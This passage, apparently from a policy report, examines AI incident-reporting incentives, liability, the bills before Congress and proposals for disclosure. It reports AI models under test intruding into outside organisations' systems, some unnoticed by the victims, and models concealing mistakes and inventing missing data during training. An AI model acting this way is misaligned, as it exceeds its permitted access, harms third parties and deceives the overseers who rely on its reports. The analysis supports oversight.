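One episode cannot settle the dispute. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they had, and to outsiders a developer that searched its logs and stayed silent looks the same as one that never searched. Official pressure did not stop disclosures immediately. Meta reported two days after the attorneys general wrote their letter, and OpenAI announced its six incidents after Alabama's subpoena. But the companies may have prepared those announcements earlier, and the California suit is too recent to have had much effect. The official actions described here targeted OpenAI, not Anthropic or Meta. Officials may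 treat companies better when they find their own incidents, or the Hugging Face intrusion may only have been more serious.

The suit makes a better test possible. If punishment suppresses reports, developers' disclosures should become rarer, vaguer or limited to incidents that outsiders already know about. Researchers would need an independent sample of test logs to distinguish suppressed reporting from a real fall in incidents.

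### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

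The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would change reporting incentives the most. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Slabe's proposed crime would also cover unintended harm, but would allow a defence of reasonable precautions.

The effect of such liability depends heavily on whether victims already know what happened. Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion, so making OpenAI liable would have given OpenAI no new reason to hide it. However, two of the organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not know what had happened to them. If a developer has to pay such victims in full as soon as it admits an intrusion, it has a financial reason not to check its old logs.

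Suppose a developer's models have caused four intrusions that the victims have not noticed. Each would support a claim for $2 million, and each victim has a 10 percent chance of finding out without being told. If the developer doesn't read its logs, it expects to pay 4 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $800,000. If it reads them and tells the victims, it pays $8 million. The table adds resident evaluators, who raise the chance of discovery to 90 percent, and then a rule that halves damages for companies that come forward. It leaves out the cost of reading the logs.

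| Rules | Developer does not look | Developer reads its logs and tells the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability only | $0.8 million | $8 million |
| Full liability and evaluators | $7.2 million | $8 million |
| Evaluators, and half damages for companies that come forward | $7.2 million | $4 million |
| Half damages for companies that come forward, no evaluators | $0.8 million | $4 million |

Neither evaluators nor reduced liability is enough alone. The draft's evaluators might therefore do more for disclosure than its liability rule, and Congress could add a reduction like the one it gave cartel members who confess and cooperate with their victims' lawsuits. The example also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects to pay for intrusions has a reason to isolate its tests properly, which would leave fewer intrusions to hide.

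### Does evidence from other industries carry over?

Much of the evidence on fear of prosecution comes from pilots, controllers and nurses. Unlike them, an AI developer that tests a dangerous model without proper isolation saves time and money. OpenAI complained in Fortune that stronger controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An AI company as a whole is therefore more like the factories in EPA's programme than like air traffic controllers. The aviation evidence is a better guide to how its engineers would behave than to how the company would.

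Like the runaway reactions inside the French chemical plant, an intrusion during a test leaves no wreckage. But a developer, unlike the plant, may keep a full record of what happened. Anthropic could search 141,000 runs afterwards, and an outside auditor could sample them at random years later.

Companies can miss incidents even when they keep logs. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four known incidents. In their letter, the attorneys general quoted a Reuters report that OpenAI's tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to four people familiar with its practices. A company that fears what its logs might reveal can also keep fewer of them or delete them sooner. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for destroying evidence, but that warning covers one company after one incident. A general rule on how long developers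 must keep test logs would do more to preserve evidence.

AI incidents can also involve concealment by the model itself, which has no equivalent in aviation. According to Fried and Sabin, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data during the training of one OpenAI model. The threat of prosecution or a promise of immunity might lead an air traffic controller to report an error, but neither can make a model do so, and laws can only influence how hard the developer looks for errors. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

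Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a government could afford to keep evaluators at all of them all year, whereas EPA can inspect only a small share of the facilities it regulates. Detection could then be far more likely than in most of the industries covered earlier. But with so few companies, researchers can't compare large groups before and after a law, as Park and colleagues did in Korea. Reports are also hard to keep anonymous, because a rival could often guess which company a description fits. And every developer hears about every lawsuit, so a single case could change behaviour across the industry, as the Schiphol case may have done within one organisation.

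Employees of AI developers talk to reporters and sometimes speak publicly. The attorneys general based their account of earlier warning signs at OpenAI partly on Reuters reporting, whose sources included those four people. This makes incidents more likely to be discovered even if the company doesn't report them, so harsh penalties probably discourage disclosure less than they would in a small plant where two people know about a near miss. The effect is weaker for incidents that only an automated monitor has detected. Requests like Alabama's could also weaken it if they make people reluctant to be identified as having raised concerns.

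A developer that admits an incident may lose customers to a rival that kept quiet, which raises L. But after disclosing, it has good reason to want the same rules for everyone. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked for a stricter version a month after the Hugging Face disclosure. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. He thought the rules could favour OpenAI and still be necessary for more advanced models.

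Hospitals may be the closest comparison for the problem of recognising incidents, because staff there often did not consider harmful events to be harm. AI companies are still deciding which kinds of model behaviour count as incidents, and OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing when the significance is unclear.

### Learning or accountability

The state AI laws do little for learning or accountability, two purposes that few reporting systems combine. Their reporting thresholds are so high that most reports would describe events the public already knew about, and the reports contain too little detail for other developers to learn from.

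Arnold and Llerena propose lowering the threshold and asking for more detail, with several measures to make reporting less costly:

- A report should be due when information would change the government's or the public's view of the risks, even if nobody has suffered harm. Unexpected behaviour and failures of security would qualify.
- A regulator should be able to refine the list of reportable events without waiting for new legislation.
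- Companies should send a short notice at first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.
- Companies should be able to combine and anonymise some reports, so that the law does not punish those that look for problems.
- Any law that ties reporting to risk assessments should set a minimum standard for the assessments. Otherwise a company can avoid reporting by assessing less.

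The last point addresses the same problem that arises when a penalty for concealment leads companies to stop looking for incidents. The combined reports suit minor events, but a regulator can't use them to hold a company responsible for a serious one.

They also want reports to reach officials who can act on them. Some state laws restrict what a state may pass on, so information relevant to national security could stay in an agency with limited authority. In Europe, the *AI Act* lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the Union with which they have an agreement.

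The reports should include direct questions, which might have helped in the Cruise case. Arnold and Llerena list several about the Hugging Face case, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took to tell those affected and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

More detailed reports would also give prosecutors more evidence. European aviation rules protect people whose infringements come to light only through a report, and lawmakers could protect AI companies in the same way. Such a rule would not have protected OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had reported it. Anthropic would have been protected for the two intrusions that the victims had not noticed.

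The aviation rules' exception for gross negligence would cause trouble for AI developers, because a company could not know in advance whether a court would find it grossly negligent. Many security experts say that basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents, according to Fried and Sabin, and Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI accepts that its controls were inadequate but says that its models improved faster than it expected. It might help to publish a short list of failures that always lose protection, as Hudson suggested for aviation. The list could include running a hacking test without checking whether the models can reach the internet, although a rule that harsh would also have denied protection to Anthropic.

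Immunity would also be hard to justify to the organisations whose systems the models entered. Lawmakers could still make companies compensate their victims, as the cartel programme does. That would leave some of L in place, so the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be much larger than SB 53's $1 million.

Lawmakers could also separate the two purposes by creating two reporting systems. A mandatory system would cover only serious incidents, including any unauthorised access to someone else's systems. It would impose a large penalty for concealment and give no immunity from victims' claims. A wider confidential system would collect near misses and odd behaviour, and prosecutors could not use those reports against the company that filed them. Dixon and Frase's hybrid proposal also combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies would sometimes classify serious incidents as near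 misses to get the better terms, so someone independent would have to check a sample of their logs.

Those checks would also show whether companies were reporting mostly minor problems, as they did to EPA. OpenAI chose which six incidents to publish in September. An outside evaluator with access to the records of all 80 losses of control could say whether those six were typical.
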